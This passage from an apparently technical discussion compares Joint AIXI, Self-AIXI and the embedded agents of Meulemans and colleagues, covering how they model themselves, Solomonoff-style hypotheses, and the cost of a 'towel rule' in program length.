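Joint AIXI and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues include their own choices in the world they model, so they are not dualists in that sense. Only the latter have a general proof that they can learn to predict themselves. Self-AIXI is a borderline case because it models its own choices but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about everything else, which is why Meulemans and colleagues call it "decoupled".

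All three agents have the same kind of hypotheses as Solomonoff's. Meulemans and colleagues use "universe" both for a machine and for the probabilities it assigns to histories. Two machines that differ only in a second lamp that the agent can neither see nor reach assign the same probabilities to histories, so the hypotheses reading applies to universes as it did to Solomonoff's programs.

The towel rule also adds little to the length of a universe program, because the program already has to produce the robot's pictures. The rule adds much more length for Kosoy's physicalist agents, because they search a physical world for their own code. Predicting the robot's next movement requires only a program that prints the right string, without such a search.
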